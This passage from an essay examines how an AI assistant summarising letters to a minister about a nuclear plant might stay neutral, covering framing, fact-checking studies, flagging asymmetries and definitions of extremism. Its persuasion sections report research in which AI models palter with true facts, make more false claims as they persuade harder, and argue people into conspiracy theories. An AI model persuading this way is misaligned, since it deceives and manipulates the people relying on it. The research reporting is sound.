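The minister is usually somewhere between these two judges. Suppose the regulator has published forty inspection reports on the plant, thirty-six good and four bad, and a letter describes only the four bad ones. A minister who knows about the other thirty-six can discount the letter. A minister who takes the four as typical will think the plant fails every inspection. The assistant could prevent much of this misunderstanding by noting that the letter comes from a group campaigning for closure and quotes four reports out of forty.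 Both camps could check that note, and it would give the minister something like the judge's knowledge of how the evidence was produced.

### Two ways to state one fact

A writer can also influence a reader without leaving anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Patients who hear one rate can work out the other, so a surgeon who wants them to have the operation can push them towards it with a sentence that is true, relevant and complete. Definitions of manipulation as hidden influence cover this case well, because patients seldom notice that the wording influences them.

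Some defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them, reply that the surgeon has no neutral option. The surgeon has to give the figure in one form or the other, and even giving both means giving one first. A cafeteria manager likewise has to put some food at eye level. They argue that if some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulation.

The encyclopedia answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, which makes the rival late. Jones isn't excused for bumping his rival out of the car just because some bumping was inevitable.

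The story shows that an effect being inevitable doesn't excuse every use a person makes of it. It doesn't settle which figure the surgeon should use, because the surgeon has to say something, whereas Jones could have stood still. Jones's bump was wrong because he aimed it. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who quotes survival rates to every patient is doing something different from one who quotes survival rates for operations they favour and fatality rates for the rest. An observer would need to hear many consultations to tell the two surgeons apart, and likewise one sentence from one letter doesn't show whether its writer chose the wording to steer the reader.

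### The filter's own wording

An assistant that summarises the letters the minister has no time to read faces the same problem as the surgeon. If the plant has had an accident in two of its 40 years, the assistant can write that it "had accidents in two years" or that it "ran for 38 years out of 40 without an accident". If the assistant rewords a sender's sentence, it adds its own slant, but if it keeps the wording, it passes on any slant the sender gave, which now appears to come from an impartial source.

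Giving both forms and letting a coin toss decide which comes first is the closest an assistant can get to influencing readers only by accident. The summaries are longer, but nobody has chosen the order to sway the reader. An office that finds this clumsy could fix one form in advance for every letter, such as always counting accidents, provided it counts blackouts the same way. It can then run the flip test on the summaries by giving the assistant a letter and its twin and comparing the wording of the results.

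Choosing what to include is harder to even out. The encyclopedia notes that plain information can steer people by what it includes, as when nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose food for health over taste. A summary form with boxes for safety and cost but none for carbon emissions would steer the minister in the same way. An assistant that cuts a two-page letter to two sentences drops most of the evidence, as the writer of Message B did.

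### Persuading with large numbers of facts

Facts are also the most effective thing an AI system can use to change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with the position on a 100-point scale and compared these participants with a control group who had no such conversation.

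The researchers also told the models to use one of eight approaches. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Approaches that drew more on psychology did worse. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

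A filter that looks for flattery, guilt and false urgency would therefore have found little to mark in the conversations that changed the most minds, while a fact-checker would have found more. Professional fact-checkers and an AI model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 otherwise, and the accurate share dropped from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across the conditions they tested.

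The false claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it said more false things but was no more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a system that needs enough facts will eventually "run out of good ones". If that is right, the number of claims persuades people, and the errors are a side effect of making so many. A rule could count claims, and both camps would agree on the count, but it would flag the careful engineer's letter as well as the padded one.

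Experiments on voters support the same conclusion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts. Support for the candidate it favoured rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, and according to Science News the model moved opponents of its candidate by about 10 points.

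Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. Scientific American reported that models arguing without evidence persuaded less. Some of the claims offered as facts in these experiments were false too, and models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so knowing the sender's aim doesn't make a reader immune to persuasion.

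A letter is less persuasive than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Still, the results suggest a simple rule for filters. If AI systems persuade mainly by giving evidence, a filter could pass any message that does so and warn only about the rest. That would be safe if evidence moved people towards the truth more readily than away from it. Experiments on political opinions can't show whether it does, because most of the positions have no agreed right answer.

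### Whether true conclusions are easier to argue for

Conspiracy theories give researchers a better test, since most of them are false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI model argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, belief fell by 11.6 points if they told the model to inform instead of persuade, by 13.8 if its replies were about half as long, and by 9.1 if participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences between these versions. But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though it told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

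A single message full of evidence can apparently change a firmly held belief. In a second experiment, one tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated.

On their own, these results support the shortcut. People who believed something false believed it less after seeing good evidence, and stories had much less effect, but the model always argued against the theory.

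In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. Except where noted in the table, the models were allowed to lie.

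| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the directions was not statistically significant, and in the last three, the direction with the larger effect varied. GPT-5.2 was an exception because it mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. That result reflects the model's behaviour and is weak evidence of how well people resist falsehoods.

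Readers' impressions didn't help them much. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and they rated it about equally unbiased in both cases. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the model got slightly better ratings when it argued against the theories. A filter trained on such ratings to recognize well-evidenced messages would sometimes learn to prefer the misleading one.

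Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also more careful about what they would say publicly. In the fourth experiment, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the model argued against it, while no model arguing in favour raised it by more than 9. A minister's decisions are public, so ministers may show some of the same caution.

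The model's advantage in arguing against conspiracy theories over promoting them was largest when it could use only accurate claims. Limiting it to accurate claims cut its power to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds and left its power to argue against them about the same, so checking facts is worthwhile. In about one in seven conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and it often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

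But where the model did make the case for the theory with accurate claims, it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o, which was free to lie. Costello and colleagues call its method paltering, or using true statements to mislead. The model picked out suggestive facts, left out context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They distinguish local truth (whether each claim is true) from global truth (whether the conclusion is true). An argument can score well on local truth and still lead to a false conclusion.

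A resident who asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter could send the minister a misleading selection of true facts without knowing it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, a common method, makes paltering more frequent and more harmful.

How well readers resist seems to depend on what they already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science and logic questions with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the first conversation, about a question the student felt sure of, the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when its answer was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the last question, where students were unsure, the adviser was no more persuasive when its answer was right.

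Students also didn't learn to distrust a bad adviser unless someone told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of students on the last question, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%. In a later experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. An adviser with a record of being wrong still talked 48% of students out of their answer without feedback, and 21% with it. Ministers rarely get such feedback. If the plant stays open, nobody can tell the minister for certain what would have happened had it closed.

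A filter therefore can't safely pass a message as fair just because it persuades by evidence. That standard would let through most of what moved people towards conspiracy theories in these experiments. Requiring the evidence to be true makes the standard much better, but Message B would still pass.

### What the assistant can do about Message B

The assistant can't tell from the text of Message B whether a lobbyist deleted the coal figures or a resident never thought of them. It therefore can't call the letter manipulative from its text alone, as with the two senders of Message C.

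An assistant could flag the omission without judging motive, but every letter omits something, so the rule would have to cover only omissions that matter. In this invented case, coal would replace the plant, so the comparison clearly matters. In a real dispute, opponents of the plant might answer that the government could build wind farms instead, or that coal deaths are irrelevant when nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. An assistant that labels the letter "misleading because it ignores coal" takes a position on both arguments.

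A better option is for the office to agree on a list of topics before the letters arrive, as it would with permitted threats. The list might include accidents, waste, cost, emissions, security of supply and the likely replacement. The assistant would then report which of these each letter covers. It would note that Message B covers accidents and cost but not the likely replacement, and that a twin describing only the deaths from coal leaves out the plant's own accidents and costs. Supporters and opponents could still argue about the list, but they would do so once, openly, and before anyone knew which letters it would affect.

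The assistant can also use other letters sent to the minister. If somebody has written about coal deaths, it can put that letter next to Message B, so that the plant's supporters decide that coal is relevant, rather than the assistant. This works only if both sides write in. It also needs some limit on the number of letters, or a group that uses software to produce a thousand of them will supply most of the replies.

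The assistant should be careful about how strongly it words anything it adds. After their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told the participants whom the model had misled what it had done, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is a good result when the theory is false, but a similar overcorrection in the nuclear plant case would mean that a warning about one side's letter had left the minister closer to the other side than if the letter had never come. A note listing the topics the letter covers is probably less likely to do this than a warning that its writer is being misleading.

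## Writing a rule against false claims

Message A says that an accident at the plant killed forty people, when in fact nobody died. The minister would learn that the figure is wrong under a rule against false claims, but not under a rule about tactics or from a note listing the letter's topics. A rule against false claims would probably do some good, since the AI model in the conspiracy-theory experiments was much worse at promoting the theories when it could use only accurate claims.

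The rule "Flag what is false" is neutral in wording because it doesn't refer to any side. Whether the assistant can apply it without judging viewpoints depends on the kind of claim it is checking.

### Four kinds of claim

Letters for closure might contain any of these sentences:

- "An accident at the plant killed forty people." This is a settled claim, because records exist and they answer the question.
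- "The plant has given children in the nearest town leukaemia." This is an unsettled claim. Evidence could answer it, but suppose that the researchers who have looked still disagree.
- "The plant reported more safety incidents this year than in any year since it opened." This is a misleading truth. The count is right, but in January the regulator began to require reports of trivial faults, so the rise doesn't mean that the plant has become less safe.
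- "The plant is too dangerous to keep open." This is an evaluative claim. It depends on how much danger is too much, and no record contains the answer.

A rule against false claims works well when the facts are settled. The assistant looks up the accident at the plant, finds no deaths, and says so. The plant's opponents may dislike this result, and it may hurt their case, but it isn't a judgment on their viewpoint. The assistant can check the number of deaths without taking a position on whether the plant should close, which is the minister's decision.

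Some claims look settled but are still disputed. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. A year later Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 fatal cancers. The estimates differ partly because they cover different populations and partly because scientists disagree about the effects of very small doses. An assistant will call "Chernobyl killed thousands" false if it checks the claim against the count of early deaths, but true if it uses Greenpeace's estimate.

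For an unsettled claim like this, the assistant can give the range of published estimates and who made them, but it shouldn't call any figure within that range false. The same applies to predictions, such as a warning that the reactor vessel will crack before winter. But a letter often attaches a checkable claim to an unsettled one. If the writer says a certain study proved the link with leukaemia, the assistant can check whether the study exists and what its authors concluded.

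Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to settle a claim, and that decision can be biased. An office might accept one report from the regulator as proof that something is safe, but require several independent studies before accepting that it is dangerous. The flip test would expose this bias if the tester used pairs of claims with similar evidence. The bias is easier to prevent if the office states, before the letters arrive, which records it will use and how much evidence it will require.

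When a claim is true but misleading, the assistant can supply the missing fact. "The regulator widened its reporting rule in January" is a settled claim that both camps can check. Calling the original claim "misleading" is riskier, because it also asserts what readers will infer and that the inference is wrong. A 2025 commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticizes the fact-checking site FactCheck.org for calling one of Donald Trump's arguments for tariffs misleading based on one economist's remark and vague references to others. It also objects to verdicts of "no evidence", arguing that nobody can search everything. The assistant can easily avoid this second problem by writing only what it knows, which is that the letter cites no source and the accident register has no such entry.

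The assistant should leave evaluative claims alone, but it has to recognise them first. "The plant is unsafe" might mean that it failed its last inspection, which can be checked, or that it poses more risk than a country should accept, which is a value judgment. Researchers have built schemes for sorting such sentences. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) separates claims worth checking from claims not worth checking and from sentences that make no factual claim. It also labels each claim by type, such as a quantity, a cause, a current law, a prediction or a personal experience. Such a scheme can help an assistant find the sentences to check, but it doesn't show which claims are settled, since people still dispute some quantities, such as the Chernobyl death toll.

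### How often fact-checkers agree

If a falsehood rule needs no viewpoint judgment, different people applying it should reach the same verdicts. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether professional fact-checkers agree with one another. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused fact-checkers of assuming that facts are never open to interpretation, so any politician who contradicts them must be lying. They also objected to judging a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one, and to ruling on predictions of events that haven't happened yet.

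Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that some of the outlets they had sampled didn't check facts regularly or consistently, and reported a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* shows that when two or three of the main American fact-checkers examined the same claim in a 2008 or 2012 campaign advert, they reached similar conclusions 95% to 100% of the time. The table covers only 150 claims.

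Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that fact-checkers could agree just as easily because they share political biases as because they share access to the truth. This is a fair point about the limits of agreement, since two checkers can give the same verdict and both be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement means only that the verdict doesn't depend on which of them gave it.

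Later studies found more disagreement among fact-checkers, mostly on the kinds of claims where one would expect it. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the Washington Post's Fact Checker with PolitiFact. The two agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods but less well on statements in the middle of the scale. PolitiFact rates partly accurate statements "Half True" if they leave out important details or take things out of context, so misleading truths tend to get that middle rating. In 2015, Morgan Marietta and colleagues compared three fact-checkers on broader questions and found that they agreed about the existence of climate change but not about the consequences of the national debt.

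The largest comparison is by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They collected over 22,000 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and 2022, and used software to find 749 claims that both had checked. The ratings were identical for 521 of them. The researchers read the other 228 by hand and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases the two organisations used different scales, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks. In 57 the claims weren't quite the same, and in 59 the checkers had focused on different things.

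With only one contradiction in 749 claims, it is hard to argue that these verdicts are mere opinion. But a filter would use the ratings as published. If it sorted them into false, true and in between, 193 of the 749 claims, about a quarter, would fall into a different group depending on which organisation the filter followed. In some of those cases the two organisations had rated different claims, so the true rate of disagreement is lower, but it is still well above one in 749.

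One of the pairs concerned a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false. PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up, though their salaries hadn't changed since 2009. The two organisations agreed on the facts but differed on how much credit to give a false claim for being close to a true one. A filter can avoid that question by reporting what happened to salaries and budgets without rating the claim.

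Agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact doesn't rule out the shared bias Uscinski suspects. *FACTors* (2025) offers some support for that suspicion. It used a language model trained to detect political bias to score fact-checking organisations' reports, and found that more organisations leaned left than right, though a significant number leaned right. The scores are only as reliable as the model, as the paper acknowledges. A bigger limitation is that the model scores text, and an article can use one side's vocabulary and still get the facts right. To find out whether the verdicts are slanted, researchers need judges from outside the profession.

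### Choosing which claims to check

A filter can favour one side even if all its verdicts are correct. Suppose the letters from each camp contain ten false claims. Eight of the claims by the plant's opponents are about accidents, while eight of those by its supporters are about electricity prices and the other two are about accidents. An assistant that checks only claims about accidents will flag eight on one side and two on the other, and all ten flags will be correct. The assistant would fail the flip test because it would not flag the false figure about blackouts in Message A's twin.

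Human fact-checkers have to choose which claims to check. According to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, one of Meta's main fact-checking partners could review only about 125 stories a month. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that organisations such as the British charity Full Fact look for claims that have spread widely or could, and for claims that social media users have reported. They don't publish every investigation, and the published ones lean towards claims they found false or misleading. These are sensible ways to spend limited time, but the published checks aren't a random sample of what politicians and campaigners say, so nobody can use them to work out which side makes more false claims.

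Fact-checking organisations also choose different claims to check. Lim found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both fact-checkers in the study. The 749 matching claims from Snopes and PolitiFact made up about 6.5% of what the two published. Snopes rated 29% of the claims it checked as true or mostly true, compared with 11% at PolitiFact. In Marietta's comparison, only PolitiFact had examined claims about the influence of racism.

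An AI assistant with a few hundred letters to read doesn't have this excuse. It can check every settled claim in every letter and report which are right as well as which are wrong. Readers seem to need both. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at posts on X, formerly Twitter, that users had asked the AI model Grok to verify. Grok gave a plain verdict of true or false on 19,042 of them, and judged 51.4% of those true. A filter that comments only on falsehoods would therefore leave a lot of mistaken doubt uncorrected. If a letter gives a correct but surprising figure for a leak and the assistant says nothing, the minister may dismiss the figure.

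If the assistant confirmed true claims, Message B would arrive with a row of ticks beside it, and the minister might take them as approval of the whole argument. The assistant should therefore put its note about missing topics next to the ticks.

The sources an assistant consults can also reintroduce a choice about which claims get checked. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested the mainstream models of the time against PolitiFact's verdicts and found that they did poorly on their own, even when they could reason at length. To be reliable, they needed a database of evidence taken from PolitiFact's own articles. Newer models may need less help. But an assistant that relies on published fact-checks will do best on claims that fact-checkers chose to check. If they have written more about radiation scares than about blackout scares,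 the assistant will catch more errors in one camp's letters than in the other's.

### When one side receives more flags

The plant's opponents might find that the assistant has flagged twice as many letters from their side as from their rivals. They could conclude that the filter is biased, or that their own side gets more things wrong. Researchers have studied this question on social media, where American conservatives have long complained of unfair treatment. Reason reported in 2024 that J.D. Vance was among those who attributed the disparity to political bias.

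Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues tested that explanation in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, which *Nature* published the same year. Mosleh (2024) summarises the work in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. The team sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election. Half had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

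The researchers then examined what both groups had shared in the month before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news websites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the other group. Since critics would say that the fact-checkers were biased, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and got the same result. It held even when only Republicans did the rating, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which ran from 2016 to 2023 and included people in 16 countries.

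*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined individual posts rather than websites, using Community Notes, a system in which users of X write short corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes in English on posts by people whose party the researchers could infer, and 60% of these notes were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that met X's condition for display, 70% were on posts by Republicans. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the corrected posts, and narrowest on the economy, where they had written 64%.

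The need for cross-party approval widened the gap between the parties. Raters approved 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats'. If Democrats had just proposed more notes out of spite, this requirement should have narrowed the gap. Democrats had also written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the gap didn't arise because Republicans outnumbered them on the platform.

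These results could mean that Republicans on these platforms shared more falsehoods, or that the standard for what counts as "false" or "low-quality" reflects one side's view of the world. The balanced raters rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that left-leaning experts mark down websites ordinary conservatives would trust. If Republicans also rate those sites as untrustworthy, the experts' politics can't be the whole explanation.

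Several other possibilities remain. The raters judged websites rather than individual stories, and an untrustworthy site can publish a true story. They judged only the 60 sites the researchers gave them. They also had no part in Twitter's decisions, so Twitter could have been harder on Trump supporters than their conduct justified, even if that conduct was worse on average. Mosleh says that unequal suspensions don't show bias by the platforms, but that the analysis doesn't rule it out.

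Community Notes cover actual posts, but a note on a falsehood that one party firmly believes will rarely win approval from both parties. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied all 1.9 million notes that had received ratings by March 2025 and concluded that the system corrects too little of the most divisive content. The ratio of 2.3 therefore describes errors that people on both sides can recognise, and the gap for other errors could be larger or smaller. The random sample of posts is also a rough baseline, because it includes every subject and doesn't show how many posts made a factual claim about politics.

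How a rule defines the offence may matter more than who the raters are. Suppose one camp misleads mostly by stating falsehoods and the other mostly by selecting true facts, as the writer of Message B did. A rule against false claims will flag the first camp more, however fair the raters are, and its members could reasonably complain that their rivals deceive people just as much. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap on X, because Community Notes can also correct posts for missing context, but it could explain a good deal of a gap in a filter that checks only for falsehood.

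For American social media in these years, the evidence better supports the first reading. Professional fact-checkers, balanced panels, Republican panels and cross-party votes on X all gave results in the same direction. So did a study of politicians, *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, which repeated its main analysis with a second, independently compiled list of untrustworthy websites. Sites on that list made up 5.9% of Republicans' links in 2016 to 2018 and 11.3% in 2020 to 2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%.

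This could change, because people can share only the falsehoods that somebody supplies. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that over 90% of the articles on "fake news" sites before the 2016 election were pro-Trump, and notes that producers of misinformation respond to what readers want. David Rand, who worked on the *Nature* paper, said that its basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation. In the nuclear plant case, nobody knows in advance which camp will send more false claims. The flip test can show whether the rule is neutral in application, which unequal numbers of flags can't.

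### AI systems as fact-checkers

The minister's assistant is an AI system, and its verdicts could be slanted even if professional fact-checkers' verdicts aren't. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity, but both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Grok belongs to Elon Musk, who accuses professional fact-checkers of bias against Republicans, so it is hard to blame that result on a left-leaning developer. But Uscinski's objection still applies, because the two models may have learned from much of the same text and may search many of the same websites, so they could share a slant that neither company intended.

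The two bots often differed, which is less encouraging for anyone building a filter. When both rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. Human fact-checkers weren't much more consistent. On a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, and the two bots agreed with them 54.5% and 57.7% of the time. A version of Grok that developers can build into their own software agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Agreement may have been so much lower on these posts than on claims that Snopes and PolitiFact both chose to check because the posts people ask about are presumably harder. Letters to a minister could be closer in difficulty to the posts.

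Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested how readers of different politics respond to AI corrections. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts. Raters scored each note from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human ones among politically neutral raters, nearly as much higher among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters' comments suggested that they found the AI's notes less opinionated and better sourced.

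The smaller lead on the right could mean that the AI's notes are slanted. It could also mean that most of the posts it corrected came from the right and that people are less grateful for corrections to their own side. Ratings can't separate these explanations. A tester would need to give the system matched pairs of false claims, equally easy to check and with one favouring each side, and compare how often it caught each side's claims.

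Some slant comes from the way developers connect a model to its task. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 31,464 notes by AI accounts. All of them called the post misleading, because X doesn't let AI writers say that a post is accurate. People used that option in almost a fifth of their notes. The AI writers marked 80% of their notes as addressing missing context, compared with 60% for people, and 68% as addressing a factual error, compared with 58%. A note can carry both labels, so these figures don't show how many posts were true but misleading. Other users approved 89% of the AI notes that got a final verdict, compared with 69% of the human ones. The most common criticism of the AI notes was that the post hadn't needed a note.

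The sender's identity can also affect a model's judgment. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale in which AI systems rated their agreement with policy statements. A statement supporting independence for Taiwan received 85% agreement when it had no source and 0% when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, which has no bearing on whether the statement is right. The experiment tested opinions rather than factual claims, but the office can easily guard against a similar bias by removing names and affiliations from each letter before the assistant checks its facts and restoring them afterwards.

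### The argument against punishing falsehood

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water board in California, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military award. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military medals. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

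Everyone on the Court accepted that his claim was false. The justices who rejected the law objected to the power it gave the government. Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, said that if the state could punish this lie merely for being false, it could draw up a list of subjects on which lying was a crime, a power with "no clear limiting principle". The state may punish perjury, fraud and defamation, but those offences involve more than a false statement. Kennedy thought the government could counter false claims to the medal by publishing a database of people who had really won it.

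Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Breyer worried that a government able to prosecute any falsehood would do so selectively. For example, it might charge a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero but ignore the same lie from people with other politics. Choosing which claims to check raises the same problem, though here the speaker could go to prison. The three dissenters would have upheld the law because lies about medals are easy to check and do no good. But even they thought it dangerous to let the state decide what is true in fields such as history and social science.

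A protective filter doesn't punish anybody. If the assistant labels Message A, its writer pays no fine and can still publish the claim about the forty deaths anywhere. The minister chose the filter and can overrule it or switch it off. The US Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about Minnesota college teachers that members of the public have no constitutional right to make the government hear their views on policy.

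This reply works as a legal argument, but only if the reader chose the filter, and it leaves some of the justices' worries unanswered. If every ministry used the same assistant, campaigners would learn to leave out anything it might wrongly flag, including true claims that are hard to prove. Breyer's worry about selective prosecutors also applies to an assistant that checks claims about accidents but not about prices.

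Kennedy's database suggests how to limit the damage. If the assistant adds a label giving the accident record next to Message A, the minister can compare the false claim with a true one. If the assistant withholds the letter, the minister never sees the false figure or the rest of the letter, some of which may be right.

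## Writing a rule against extreme positions

A rule against false claims would not catch Message D, which argues calmly and from good sources that the country should abolish all large power plants. If the letter worries the minister's staff, the reason is its conclusion. Some of them might want the assistant to label or hold back extreme positions. That would be a content criterion, like the rule against false claims. But people call a position extreme for at least three reasons: it is far from what most people believe, it calls for violence or for taking away other people's rights, or an authority has put its supporters on a list.

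### Far from what most people believe

*What is extremism?*, a guide on a British politics website, begins with the everyday meaning, which is vocal or active opposition to conventional values. An assistant could use opinion polls to apply this meaning, but its verdicts would depend on where and when the polls were taken.

On 1 February 1959, two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections. About 95% opposed it in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, while majorities in Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva supported it. A letter in favour of votes for women was therefore extreme in one part of Switzerland and ordinary in another. Twelve years later, two-thirds of the men who voted were in favour, so a filter that followed majority opinion would have classified the same letter as extreme in 1959 but not after the second vote.

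A filter against extreme positions protects prevailing beliefs, whether or not they are right. In 1750 it would have held back a British letter against slavery and delivered one defending it. It also holds back the views that the minister is least likely to hear from anyone else.

A rule that measures distance from current policy favours whichever side wants no change, however evenly the assistant applies it. This rule is neutral in wording and can even pass a flip test. If the assistant flags Message D, it should also flag an equally unpopular proposal from the other camp, such as replacing every other source of electricity with reactors within ten years. But keeping the plant open is current policy, so the rule still favours the side that wants to keep it open.

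If a poll has found that 3% of the public agrees with Message D, the assistant could report that figure, and both camps could check it. But putting the figure on a letter would also pressure the minister to conform, so the office should keep poll figures off the letters and provide them when the minister asks.

### Calling for violence or the removal of rights

A rule against calls for violence tests conduct, so an office can write one without taking a view on the cause. It would cover both a letter urging people to cut the plant's power lines and one urging them to wreck wind turbines. The Terrorism Act 2000, which the Home Affairs Committee's *Combatting new forms of extremism* (2026) reprints, works the same way. It covers serious violence, serious damage to property and some other acts, if someone does or threatens them to influence a government or intimidate the public for any political,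 religious, racial or ideological cause.

The office would have to exempt lawful force, or a request for armed guards at the plant would break the rule. It can use the criminal law to define which force is lawful. A test that ignores the political cause behind the violence raises a harder problem, because it treats an uprising against a dictator like an attack on an elected parliament. The Terrorism Act applies to acts against foreign governments too. Someone who thinks the uprising is justified will find the rule unjust, but an exception for good causes would require deciding which causes are good.

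A rule against removing people's rights needs a list of rights, and people disagree about what belongs on it and how to read it. Opponents of abortion say it violates a right to life, and supporters say a ban violates a woman's right to control her own body. People could disagree about the plant in the same way, with one camp citing the right of future generations to uncontaminated land and the other citing the right of hospital patients to a reliable power supply.

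### The British definition

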